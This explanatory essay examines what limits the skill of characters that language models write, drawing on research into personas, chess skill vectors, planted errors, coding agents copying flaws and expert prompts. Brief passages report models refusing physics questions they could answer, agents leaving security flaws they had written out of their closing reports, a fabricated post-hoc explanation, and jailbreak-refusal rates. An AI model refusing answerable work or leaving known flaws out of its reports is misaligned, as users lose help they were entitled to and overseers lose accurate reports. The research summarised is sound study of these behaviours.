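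A character's genuine competence is limited by the model's own ability, because the model has to produce the character's work itself, as it did for the masterful translator. The limit doesn't apply to apparent competence, since a model can call any character a genius. The abilities of the people whose text the model learned from don't set the limit, so the theory leaves open whether a character could outperform all of them.

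A formula in *R²A* (2026), a study of how models adopt personas, makes the ceiling easier to see. It separates the persona a model selects from how well the model then carries that persona out. In a simplified form,

chance of success = Σ q(z) × s(z),

where q(z) is the probability that the prompt leads the model to write character z, and s(z) is how often that character succeeds. Suppose that a physics question has an 80% chance of producing a careful physicist, who is right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance of producing a muddled student, who is right 30% of the time (invented figures). The overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82%. A better prompt could guarantee the physicist and raise this to 95%. Going any higher would take a better character, and the best one the model can write is the ceiling.

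*R²A* presents its formula as a description of behaviour that does not require the model to have separate parts for choosing a character and performing one. The ceiling is also hard to measure, because someone may always find a better prompt.

### The Assistant and its author

Marks and colleagues apply these ideas to the Assistant, the character most people talk to. In their persona selection model, a base model learns to write a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines this one. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves.

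Some later experiments support this. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes further training a model on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, but the characters' traits and habits could still carry over to it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can strengthen a trait by pushing the model's activity along its vector. Vectors taken from early in a base model's training still worked on the model after post-training, which suggests that post-training kept the old traits and adjusted their strength.

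But these experiments suggest only that the Assistant's personality and habits come from characters the base model had already learned. A skill such as long division could have a different origin.

Marks and colleagues discuss skill mainly by analogy with an author. A character in a story might say that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, which is possible because there is no floor on how little a character can know. Or the author may have wanted the character to be right but believed the same false thing, in which case the author's knowledge was a ceiling on the character's. A stranger possibility is that the number serves some purpose outside the story, such as a coded message to readers.

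The analogy explains why an assistant can combine humanlike intentions with odd mistakes. Its intentions come from characters in the training text, many of whom try to answer questions helpfully and correctly. It is fairly easy for a model to write a character who tries to do this, but the character succeeds only if the model produces the right answer each time, and the questions that are hard for a model are not always hard for a person. Marks and colleagues mention models with advanced mathematical abilities that have said 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". They suggest that the model was trying to write a competent Assistant and could not do it properly, since no mathematician would make these mistakes.

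Changing the scene can often show whether a character's mistake was intended or came from a gap in the model's knowledge. If a careful physicist written by the same model always gives the correct answer, 100°C, the first character's mistake was probably part of the characterization. If no character ever gets it right, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

Without a test like this, the analogy can explain too much. A correct answer can be attributed to a capable Assistant, and a wrong one either to an Assistant who was meant to be wrong or to a model that fell short. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose outside the character would count against their theory, but such a purpose may be hard to recognize from a single wrong answer.

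They are also unsure how complete the theory is, because a post-trained model might have goals of its own that do not belong to any character. In one of their experiments, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes or one it dislikes, depending on a coin flip, and the model has to continue the user's message with the result. In one version, 88% of its continuations gave the result that led to the task it liked, and 1% gave the other result. The base model it came from was typically close to even. The model was writing as the user, so the Assistant's preference had somehow spread beyond that character. They think several theories could explain this, including their own.

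The most important question about skill is whether post-training can give the Assistant new abilities or only bring out those the base model already had. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training, including training by reward, could make models less like the characters they started from, but they had not noticed this happening during 2025.

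### What published work leaves out

All of these theories assume that text contains enough information to learn a skill from. The software engineer Steve Newman questions this in *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model. People mostly publish finished work, so a model can read the Sherlock Holmes stories without seeing how Arthur Conan Doyle came up with the plots, or read working code without seeing the hours of debugging behind it. Newman points out that schools teach creative writing rather than stories, because students have to learn the process. A model trained on the results might learn what expert work looks like without learning how to do it.

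A puzzle from the game Countdown shows how much a written solution can leave out. The player has to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. A published solution might read (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which is easy to follow but doesn't show how anyone found it. The player may have tried several combinations, seen that each came out too high or too low, and gone back to an earlier idea. Someone who had read a thousand such solutions would know what the next one should look like but might still have no method for finding it.

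Textbooks explain long multiplication step by step, and programmers post their failed attempts on forums when they ask for help, so Newman puts it too strongly when he writes that language models aren't taught any algorithms. But text that shows this kind of working seems to be scarce. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model to examine 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. Checking one's work and backing out of a failed approach were infrequent, even though mathematicians show their working more than most people do.

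Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested whether the missing material matters. They regard web text as a compressed record of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages from mathematical web pages, then further trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages with these reconstructed thoughts added. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% for the same model trained on the original pages.

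Some of this gain could have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of mathematics, since it was a much stronger model. Training on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages, a simpler kind of rewriting, raised the score to 19.4%, so reconstructing the thoughts added only about six points more. But in a separate experiment, after a little initial help, the small model wrote the thoughts for its own training and kept improving for at least three rounds. The results support Newman's view that ordinary text is a poor record of how people solve problems, and suggest that a model can recover some of what is missing.

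### Doing the omitted work on the page

A character can write out the intermediate steps before presenting finished work, as a student does in an exam. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so the next step can use it.

Newman's own example, 3523 × 5573, is a good test of this reply. He reports that GPT-4 got it wrong in all ten of his attempts. A model asked for only the answer has to start writing an eight-digit number before it has written any working. It can easily produce a number that looks right, because the answer must be a little over 19 million (3500 × 5500 is 19,250,000) and must end in 9 (3 × 3 is 9). For example, 19,633,579 is very convincing but wrong.

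Here is the same calculation with the working:

- 3523 × 3 = 10,569
- 3523 × 70 = 246,610
- 3523 × 500 = 1,761,500
- 3523 × 5000 = 17,615,000
- Total: 19,633,679

When a character writes out a long multiplication, each line before the final addition requires no more than multiplying by a single digit and appending zeros. Training text contains many explanations of these steps and of the addition. If the character writes every line correctly, it has done the multiplication, whether or not the model could have produced the total in one go.

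Andreas explains that reasoning in writing before answering should help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning and search can need far more. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep the results. How skilled a character can be therefore depends partly on how much it can write before answering. In the nested-sentence test described earlier, Claude became much more accurate on the complex sentences when it could reason first, which is consistent with this explanation.

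Long working also creates more chances to slip. The calculation above involves sixteen single-digit multiplications and an addition eight columns wide, or about 24 small steps. If a model got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, it would get the whole calculation right about 79% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 29%. A careful character would therefore check the result. One old method is to add up the digits of each number repeatedly until a single digit remains. The two factors give 4 and 2, and 4 × 2 is 8, so the answer should also give 8. The correct total does, while 19,633,579 gives 7. (The check would not notice two digits in the wrong order.)

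A model can also write out working that doesn't improve its answers. Gandhi and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small Llama model before training it by reward to play Countdown. When prepared with examples that included checking and backtracking, it matched or exceeded a Qwen model that reached about 60%. When prepared with placeholder text of the same length, it reached only about 30–35%, roughly the same as with no preparation, so the extra length had not helped. Examples that showed good problem-solving habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct ones.

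Multiplication is an easy case for the reply because the steps are known in advance. Newman doubted that the same approach would work for tasks like writing a textbook, where the author may discover halfway through a chapter that an earlier one needs to introduce another idea. A list of steps written at the start can't account for this, so the character has to notice the problem, go back and change the plan, which ordinary text seldom shows anyone doing. Andreas points out that written working also takes up space in the model's context that could otherwise describe the character and the situation. Space was tight in 2022, when models could read only a few thousand tokens at a time.

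Newman acknowledged that models might learn to talk themselves through complex tasks, especially if developers added suitable examples to the training. He wrote in a later essay that OpenAI's o1 and Google's AlphaProof both relied on training data that showed the path to a solution as well as the solution. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes companies spending billions of dollars on such data, paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions with example answers and reasoning. These examples largely support Newman's point about ordinary text, but his objection is weaker for models whose training includes the missing steps.

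The argument that a model cannot learn a skill from text remains strong for skills that experts cannot easily put into words. A mechanic may know from the feel of the wrench that a rusted nut is about to snap, but could write several pages about changing a tyre without conveying that feel.

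## What decides how skilled the character is?

The same model can write either a careful mechanic or Ruth, and which one it writes depends largely on what the text so far suggests about the person doing the work.

### Estimating skill from the text so far

Someone who reads half a page of homework can usually guess how good the rest will be. An ideal predictor would use the same kind of guess:

P(next | context) = Σ P(skill | context) × P(next | context, skill),

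where the sum runs over the possible levels of skill. P(skill | context) is how likely each level is, given the text so far, and P(next | context, skill) is how likely a writer at that level would be to continue in a particular way. The formula has the same shape as the one in *R²A*, with levels of skill in place of characters. What it adds is an account of how the text changes the odds. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the writer is an expert by a ratio, namely how likely an expert would be to produce that evidence divided by how likely a novice would be.

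Suppose experts answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time and novices 40% of the time, and the training text contains four novices for every expert (all invented figures). Without other evidence about the writer, the probability that the writer is an expert is 20%, so the model's answers will be right 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the time.

A cue that is 16 times more likely to come from an expert than a novice, such as a technical term used correctly, raises the odds that the writer is an expert to 16 to 4, or 80%. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. Then the writer gets a question wrong. Experts do this 10% of the time and novices 60%, so the mistake is six times more likely to come from a novice. The odds fall to 4 to 6, or 40%, and the next answer has only a 60% chance of being right. A correct answer is only 2.25 times more likely to come from an expert,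 so the writer would need three correct answers in a row to get back above 80%.

These figures assume that the model can answer as well as a real expert. If its version of an expert is right only 50% of the time, the cue still makes an expert 80% likely, but accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48%. Further cues could never raise it above 50%. The text may still sound thoroughly expert, because vocabulary is much easier to imitate than correct answers.

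An expert like this would also be hard to keep up over a long text, because the model's own answers become part of the context. If the model evaluates them by the standard of real experts, a character who is wrong half the time will soon look like a novice, and the model will start writing her as one. With these figures, she would need to get about 69% of her answers right to stop the odds that she is an expert from drifting downwards. Only mistakes that the model can detect would count against her.

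Post-training changes the starting odds by making careful and knowledgeable replies more likely. It may also change how strongly a model responds to the context. But the formula describes what an ideal predictor would do, and real models might not work this way at all.

### A model that played chess below its ability

The clearest evidence that a model estimates skill comes from chess. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two small language models trained on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character from the written moves alone, in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or the players' strength.

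The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish more often than not. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying games it had memorized.

Karvonen then tested whether the model kept track of the board, using linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In games the model had not trained on, the probes correctly identified what was on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, Karvonen took a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the internal board, leaving the written moves unchanged. The edit raised the share of the model's next moves that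 would be legal with that piece missing from 40.5% to 92.0%. The model was therefore choosing its moves partly by using an internal board that it had learned to build from text.

Another probe classified chess players by skill, separating those with Elo ratings below 1550 from those rated above 2050 (stronger players have higher ratings). It was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network, so some of the difference in skill is easy to read from the moves, but training the network clearly raised the probe's accuracy.

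This shows that the model's activity contained information about skill, though not that the model acted on it. Karvonen tested this by averaging the model's internal activity over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The result is a *skill vector*, which one can add to the model's activity to push it towards strong play or subtract to push it towards weak play. The model played 5,000 games against Stockfish under each condition, with these win rates (a draw counts as half a win):

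| Start of the game | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

In a normal game, subtracting the vector made the model play far worse, but adding it made little difference. Karvonen suggests this is because the players in the training games were, on average, already stronger than the model. (Some other chess models have outplayed the people they learned from.) If the model was already predicting the moves of players better than itself, trying to predict even stronger players could not help much. The model's own ability would then be the limit, as in the 48% example.

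After 20 random opening moves, a game looks like one between two people who barely know how to play. Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 such games, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The model seems to have played badly because it was predicting bad players. Adding the skill vector raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, although the vector was the same in every position and so could not have indicated which move to make. The smaller model's win rate also rose, from 15.7% to 31.3%.

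Karvonen reports the best result from several strengths of vector, which inflates the figure a little, but a different vector, taken from the probe, did almost as well at 42.2%. A more serious doubt is that adding the vector may have helped partly by making the model's activity look more like its activity in an ordinary game, since games between strong players are probably the least like random play. The probe was also trained only on ordinary games, so its readings on random ones are less reliable. Even with the vector, the model did much worse than it did from a normal start, perhaps because the positions were unfamiliar. Still, the model had plainly been playing below its ability, and the simplest explanation is that it had treated the random moves as a sign of weak players.

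### When a model's own mistakes are in the context

In most scenes, unlike in Karvonen's experiment, the model writes the character's mistakes itself and then has to continue from them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens next in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

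They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. A total that starts from a wrong number will usually stay wrong, so they counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The length and format of the conversation stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference.

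Larger models handled long conversations better, but not errors in the earlier answers. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, both very large, were close to perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but got steadily worse as the share of wrong ones rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and describe it as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

That description matches the skill formula well, but a long list of wrong totals could also be evidence that the task is not ordinary addition. A model might then look for some other rule without having estimated anybody's skill.

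Models post-trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. When the Qwen3 models reasoned first, they were about as accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training by reward may have made these models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have ignored their old answers, since their written reasoning did not refer back to them. Models without this training also did better when the researchers deleted the earlier turns. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

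### Code that continues other code

This matters to programmers because a coding assistant usually has to continue code that somebody else wrote, bugs included. OpenAI studied this in 2021 with Codex, an early code-writing model with the same name as the company's present coding agent. Each prompt gave Codex three example problems with solutions, followed by a new problem. Codex solved fewer of the new problems when the example solutions contained subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one, than when they were correct. The gap was wider for larger models, and telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

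This is expected if a predictor gets better at recognizing careless authors as it grows. OpenAI thought it unlikely that the bugs had much effect simply by confusing Codex, because its training data contained many similar bugs.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a much larger effect. They gave models half-finished solutions with a single operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus. CodeGen-2B correctly finished 54.9% of the original half-solutions but only 3.1% of the altered ones. It solved 9.3% when it had no code to continue.

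Dinh and colleagues read samples of the failures and found that the most common problem, in about 90% of cases, was that the model had not reacted to the bug. It wrote its usual ending, which would have worked with the original code. Suppose a program is meant to add up deposits and withdrawals and report whether the balance ever falls below zero. If an earlier line now subtracts each amount instead of adding it, the usual ending gives the wrong answer, however expertly the model writes it. The model also had no way to go back and correct the line. Most of this drop is therefore weak evidence that the bug made the model write like a novice, since a model that had lowered its estimate of skill should have changed what it wrote.

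### Careless author, confused model or copied flaw?

Bad context can lead to bad work for several reasons, each of which predicts a different pattern of errors. If unusual input merely confuses a model, any odd input should make its work worse, even if it doesn't look like the work of an unskilled person. If the model copies the flaws it sees, it should repeat those particular flaws and do everything else as well as before. If it estimates the author's skill and writes to match, one kind of carelessness in the context should lead to other kinds in its work.

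An experiment with disabled code is evidence against simple confusion as the explanation. Programmers often disable code by marking it as a comment, then leave it in the file. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 pieces of Python code with known defects, cut out the defective lines and put them back nearby as a comment. They then had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap. The assistants wrote more defects than they did with no comment or with a random piece of disabled code. Random disabled code also clutters the file, so clutter alone can't explain the result.

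The disabled code came from the gap the assistants had to fill, so they may have used it as a guide to what belonged there. The defects therefore don't necessarily show that the assistants had inferred that the author was unskilled. They still wrote defects when half of the disabled code was missing, so they weren't just copying it character by character, but they could have been completing its pattern. Telling them to ignore the disabled code reduced the defects by no more than 21.84%.

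Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, ran a more direct test on current models in agent loops. They used 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects where a programmer could easily introduce a memory error that an attacker might exploit. Each gap appeared in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it did not. The task was the same in both, and the agents could have worked out the safe solution in either.

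All five models, including the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the version with the unsafe code. The share of solutions that compiled and resisted a known attack was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

A second experiment helps explain why. Agents had to build a web application in a folder next to several finished ones, which they did not need for the task. When the neighbouring applications had kinds of security flaws that the new one could also have, the agents' success rate was 3.4 points lower on average than with no neighbours. Other kinds of flaws led to only small, inconsistent changes, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. If the agents had concluded that their colleagues were careless and were writing as one of them, they should have become more careless in general.

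So these agents seem to have mainly copied particular flaws. A weak general effect is still possible, since even related flaws did only modest damage in this experiment. The agents' own explanations also suggest copying. When Sun and colleagues asked them why they had written the unsafe C and C++ code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project. Explanations given afterwards are not very reliable, as o3's imaginary laptop showed, but these agree with the measurements.

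The agents often had the knowledge they needed. When asked to review the unsafe code they had just written, they found the relevant flaw 69.9% of the time, but none of the models mentioned it in more than 11.8% of its closing messages. The context made them perform below their ability, as it did with Karvonen's chess model, though probably for a different reason. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed but did not close the gap between safe and unsafe projects. In the web experiment, agents given this warning also benefited less from good examples than agents told to follow the existing style, so the warning seems to have made them rely less on all the existing code, good or bad.

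The skill formula would fit the results if skill were divided into many separate habits. A programmer can be careful with passwords and careless with memory, and a good predictor would learn to treat these separately. But a model that estimates the author's habit of omitting one particular check behaves almost exactly like a model that copies the omission. A single level of skill works better for chess, where one player makes all the moves on each side and a rating sums up ability quite well. Large software projects have many authors, so a flaw in one file is weak evidence about whoever writes the next.

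### Ordinary competence includes ordinary mistakes

A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in its prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 bugs that programmers had made and later corrected. They showed models the code leading up to each bug and had them write the next line. GPT-4o wrote the corrected line 151 times and the original bug 152 times. Of all the lines closer to the bug than to the correction, 82.61% matched the bug exactly.

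Guo and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the bugs, which come from a widely used public collection. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked this for a different collection of 16,899 bugs by searching public code that their models had trained on. For 67% of the bugs, they found neither the faulty line nor its correction, yet the models still wrote the faulty line more often than the corrected one. Having seen only the faulty version made this tendency stronger. Memorization therefore explains only part of the effect.

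This behavior makes sense for a predictor, because the person who wrote the preceding lines did go on to make the mistake, and it was plausible enough to get into the project. The code need not suggest a novice. If a model's default author is an ordinary competent programmer, the model will write the mistakes such programmers make. But the test contains only places where a programmer made a mistake, so it can't show how often models write bugs in general.

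The models may also have been unable to detect that these lines were wrong. Al-Kaswan and colleagues think the models had some ability to do so, because the least probable token in the corrected line was usually more probable than the least probable token in the faulty one. For StarCoder2-7B, this was true of 76% of the pairs that were not in its training data. But a comparison that used every token in the line favoured the correction in only 57% of those pairs, so the evidence that the model could detect the errors is fairly weak.

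### Failing because the story calls for it

A character in a story can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. There might not be much of a story if the safecracker opened the safe right away. Thieves' first plans go wrong, detectives arrest the wrong man before they find the right one, and wise old teachers lose fights so that their pupils have to take over. A model that has learned these patterns will tend to make characters fail at the points where characters in stories usually do.

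The skill formula leaves this out. Suppose a scene establishes beyond doubt that a character is an expert who would normally be right 90% of the time, but the plot requires her to fail in 30% of such scenes (invented figures again). Her success rate is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and no further evidence of her skill can raise it. Some evidence might even lower it. If a bomb-disposal officer is introduced as someone who has never made a mistake, she may well be about to make her first. Writing an expert prompt in the style of a thriller carries this risk.

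The plot can also make a character succeed, but only at things the narrator can simply announce, such as opening a safe. When the character has to give a right answer, the model must be able to work it out. A character's genuine competence therefore can't exceed the model's ability, though the plot can always lower it by calling for a wrong answer.

A failure that serves the story usually has consequences on the page, such as an alarm going off or another character noticing the mistake. Ruth's mistakes with the jack have no consequences, and the narrator seems as unaware of them as she is, so they look like the model's own. This is only a rough guide, since a mystery writer may deliberately include an error that nobody notices until the last chapter.

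A better check is to change the scene, as with the character who got the boiling point of water wrong, this time by removing the drama. The same bomb-disposal officer, described in the same words, could write out the procedure for a training manual instead of carrying it out with ten seconds left on the clock. If she now gets every step right, the thriller setting probably made her fail.

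## Does asking for an expert make the work better?

An *expert prompt* tells a model that it is an expert or is writing an expert character. The masterful French translator was an early example. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended similar prompts in their guides, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". In most tests on post-trained models, expert prompts change how an answer reads more than whether it is right, although they should make answers more accurate if the text so far determines how skilled a character is.

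### What the masterful translator scored

Reynolds and McDonell tested their translator on a standard set of French sentences, using two sizes of GPT-3. They scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. For comparison, they tried the format from OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper and a plain prompt that contained only "French:", the phrase and "English:". They also tried both of these formats with examples of translated phrases.

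| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the smaller model, a prompt that mentioned a masterful translator scored three points higher than one with only two language names and a colon. On the larger model, mentioning the translator made no difference to the score.

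Reynolds and McDonell concluded that prompts like these help the model locate a task it has already learned. Ten translated sentences are too few to teach anyone French, but they show what kind of document this is. Adding a single example lowered the plain colon prompt's score by more than five points on both models, apparently because it misled them into treating the example as an earlier part of the same story. Praising the translator doesn't clarify the task further once the prompt has made it clear.

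The experiment covered one language pair, and its scores for OpenAI's format were often well below OpenAI's published scores. OpenAI also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table, so examples may do more than identify the task.

### Cleverer machines and bird experts

By 2022, people who experimented with GPT-3 were telling a story about a user who got a poor answer, then told the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the right one. The essayist Henrik Karlsson (2022) recommended a similar trick, adding "Answers by a SOTA AI" to the prompt (SOTA means state of the art). He wrote that this reduced the error rate, but he gave no figures.

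One success of this kind is weak evidence. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, asking again in the same words after a wrong answer will also seem to fix it 40% of the time. Karlsson liked to resubmit each prompt at least five times and kept the answers he found most useful.

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of asking for an expert in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave Vicuna-13B, a small post-trained model, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects from school to professional level. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose "if you were" a particular character. For high-school computer science, for example, they compared a high-school computer science expert with experts in other sciences and experts in unrelated fields. In all four broad areas of the test, the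 model scored highest as the matching expert, lower as experts in neighbouring subjects, and lowest as experts in unrelated fields. In subjects where it scored barely above chance, such as high-school macroeconomics, the choice of expert made little difference.

They also had models describe 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car, removed the names, and measured how well an image-recognition program could match the descriptions to photographs. ChatGPT's descriptions worked about twice as well when it played an expert in the right subject. The program correctly matched about 4% of the car photographs when ChatGPT played a two-year-old, and 54.9% when it played a twenty-year-old.

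So the choice of character can matter a great deal, but these experiments mostly compared characters with one another. Even the "neutral" condition for the MMLU questions used characters: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. A model that describes birds better as an ornithologist than as a car mechanic may do no better than it would with no character. The results would look much the same whether the right expert helped or the wrong expert did harm.

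### Twelve prompts and two hard tests

Separating these possibilities requires a comparison prompt with no character. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, included one in its tests of six post-trained models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models took two multiple-choice tests. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% of them right, and skilled outsiders get 34% even with access to the web. The second test used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

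One of the twelve prompts added nothing to the question. Eight described the model as a "world-class expert" in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, maths, economics or history. The other three described it as a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert prompt reliably beat the plain prompt for any model, even when the expert matched the question's field. The only significant gain came from the young-child prompt, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model, and an occasional odd result isn't very surprising among dozens of comparisons.

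On MMLU-Pro, expert prompts produced no significant gain for five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the engineering expert prompt, for example, raised accuracy by 8.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, gained nothing.

The prompts for ignorant characters often did harm. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the four-year-old lowered GPT-4o's. Expert prompts could also do harm. When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in another field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 tries per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The model still had its knowledge of physics, but it was writing a character, such as an economist, who might well decline a physics question.

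These results have two main limits. All twelve prompts came with a standing instruction that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so even the plain prompt contained some flattery. The test was also multiple-choice, so it recorded only whether the answer was right and would not measure any improvement in the explanation.

### Why it is easier to make a character worse

A character can be much less skilled than the model writing it, but not more skilled. A prompt can therefore lower performance a long way, but can raise it only if the model would otherwise have worked below its ability. Post-training leaves less room for improvement because it makes careful and knowledgeable replies the default. If an assistant already answers as a careful expert 95% of the time, even a perfect expert prompt can improve only the other 5%. Karvonen's chess model showed a similar asymmetry. In normal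 games, pushing it towards weak play made it play much worse, while pushing it towards strong play hardly helped.

Asking for an expert can help more when the model's default answer is poor. The Professor Smith prompt, for example, made GPT-3 noticeably more truthful on questions where it tended to repeat popular mistakes. The stories about supersmart machines come from the same period. These early successes are therefore compatible with the disappointing results on later models, whose developers had already made the default answer much better.

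Playing an ignorant character lowered the models' scores less than one might expect, though. A real four-year-old would do no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, but Basil and colleagues report significant drops there for only two of the six models. The other four apparently answered its doctoral-level questions about as well as before. Post-training may have taught these models to look for the correct answer whatever character they are playing, which would also explain why expert prompts had so little effect on them.

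### Answers that sound more expert

Expert prompts have clearer effects on open-ended tasks, which make up much of what people ask models to do. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions spanning 38 kinds of expertise. It answered each question with no role, with a generic expert role, and with roles that two automatic methods picked from a prepared list. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers out of five without being told which prompt had produced them.

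The overall score barely changed, from 4.390 with no role to 4.382 with the better of the automatic methods, but depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Answers written with the role were longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. Accuracy did not improve (4.05 without the role and 4.01 with it).

A depth score reflects how expert an answer looks to its judge, so it measures something close to depicted competence. These answers looked more expert but were no more accurate, at least as rated by another language model. The extra depth could still be useful. Roles helped slightly on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs. The plain prompt did better on requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates lowers inflation.

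*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a similar split in small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A very short expert prompt lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. Yet the long prompts helped most on tasks that depend on format and tone. When asked for an email requesting feedback on a report, a model prompted as a writing expert added a subject line and a numbered list of questions, which raised its score from 7 to 9 out of 10. With a "Safety Monitor" persona, the model refused 70.9% of attempts to get around its rules, up from 53.2%.

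A model did worse when asked to answer as a maths expert on a question about how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. The model got this right without a character, but as a maths expert it counted nine outcomes that total less than 3.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an expert prompt strengthens habits from post-training, such as following a format, and that this interferes with recall of facts the model learned in pretraining. This may explain some of their results, but others probably have different causes. With expert prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Forgetting facts would not normally push a model below chance. The model may instead have stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program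 could read. Some of the losses in written tasks could also be noise. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the stated uncertainties were 0.58 and 1.0.

The choice of expert hardly mattered for the two models that had been further trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On the written tasks, one model's score rose from 6.51 to 6.73 with matching experts and to 6.75 with characters chosen regardless of subject, so the small gain didn't come from the character's expertise. The other model's score fell from 6.78 to 6.73 in both cases.

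Hu and colleagues also built PRISM, a system that keeps the expert's style only where it helps. The model wrote its own practice questions, answered each with and without an expert prompt, and compared the two answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. The researchers then trained a small add-on to imitate the expert-prompted answers that won both comparisons, and a switch to control when the add-on is used. On Mistral-7B, using a matching expert prompt for every request lowered the combined score from 79.9 to 71.4, while PRISM raised it to 81.5 and left MMLU accuracy unchanged.

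### A test on newer models

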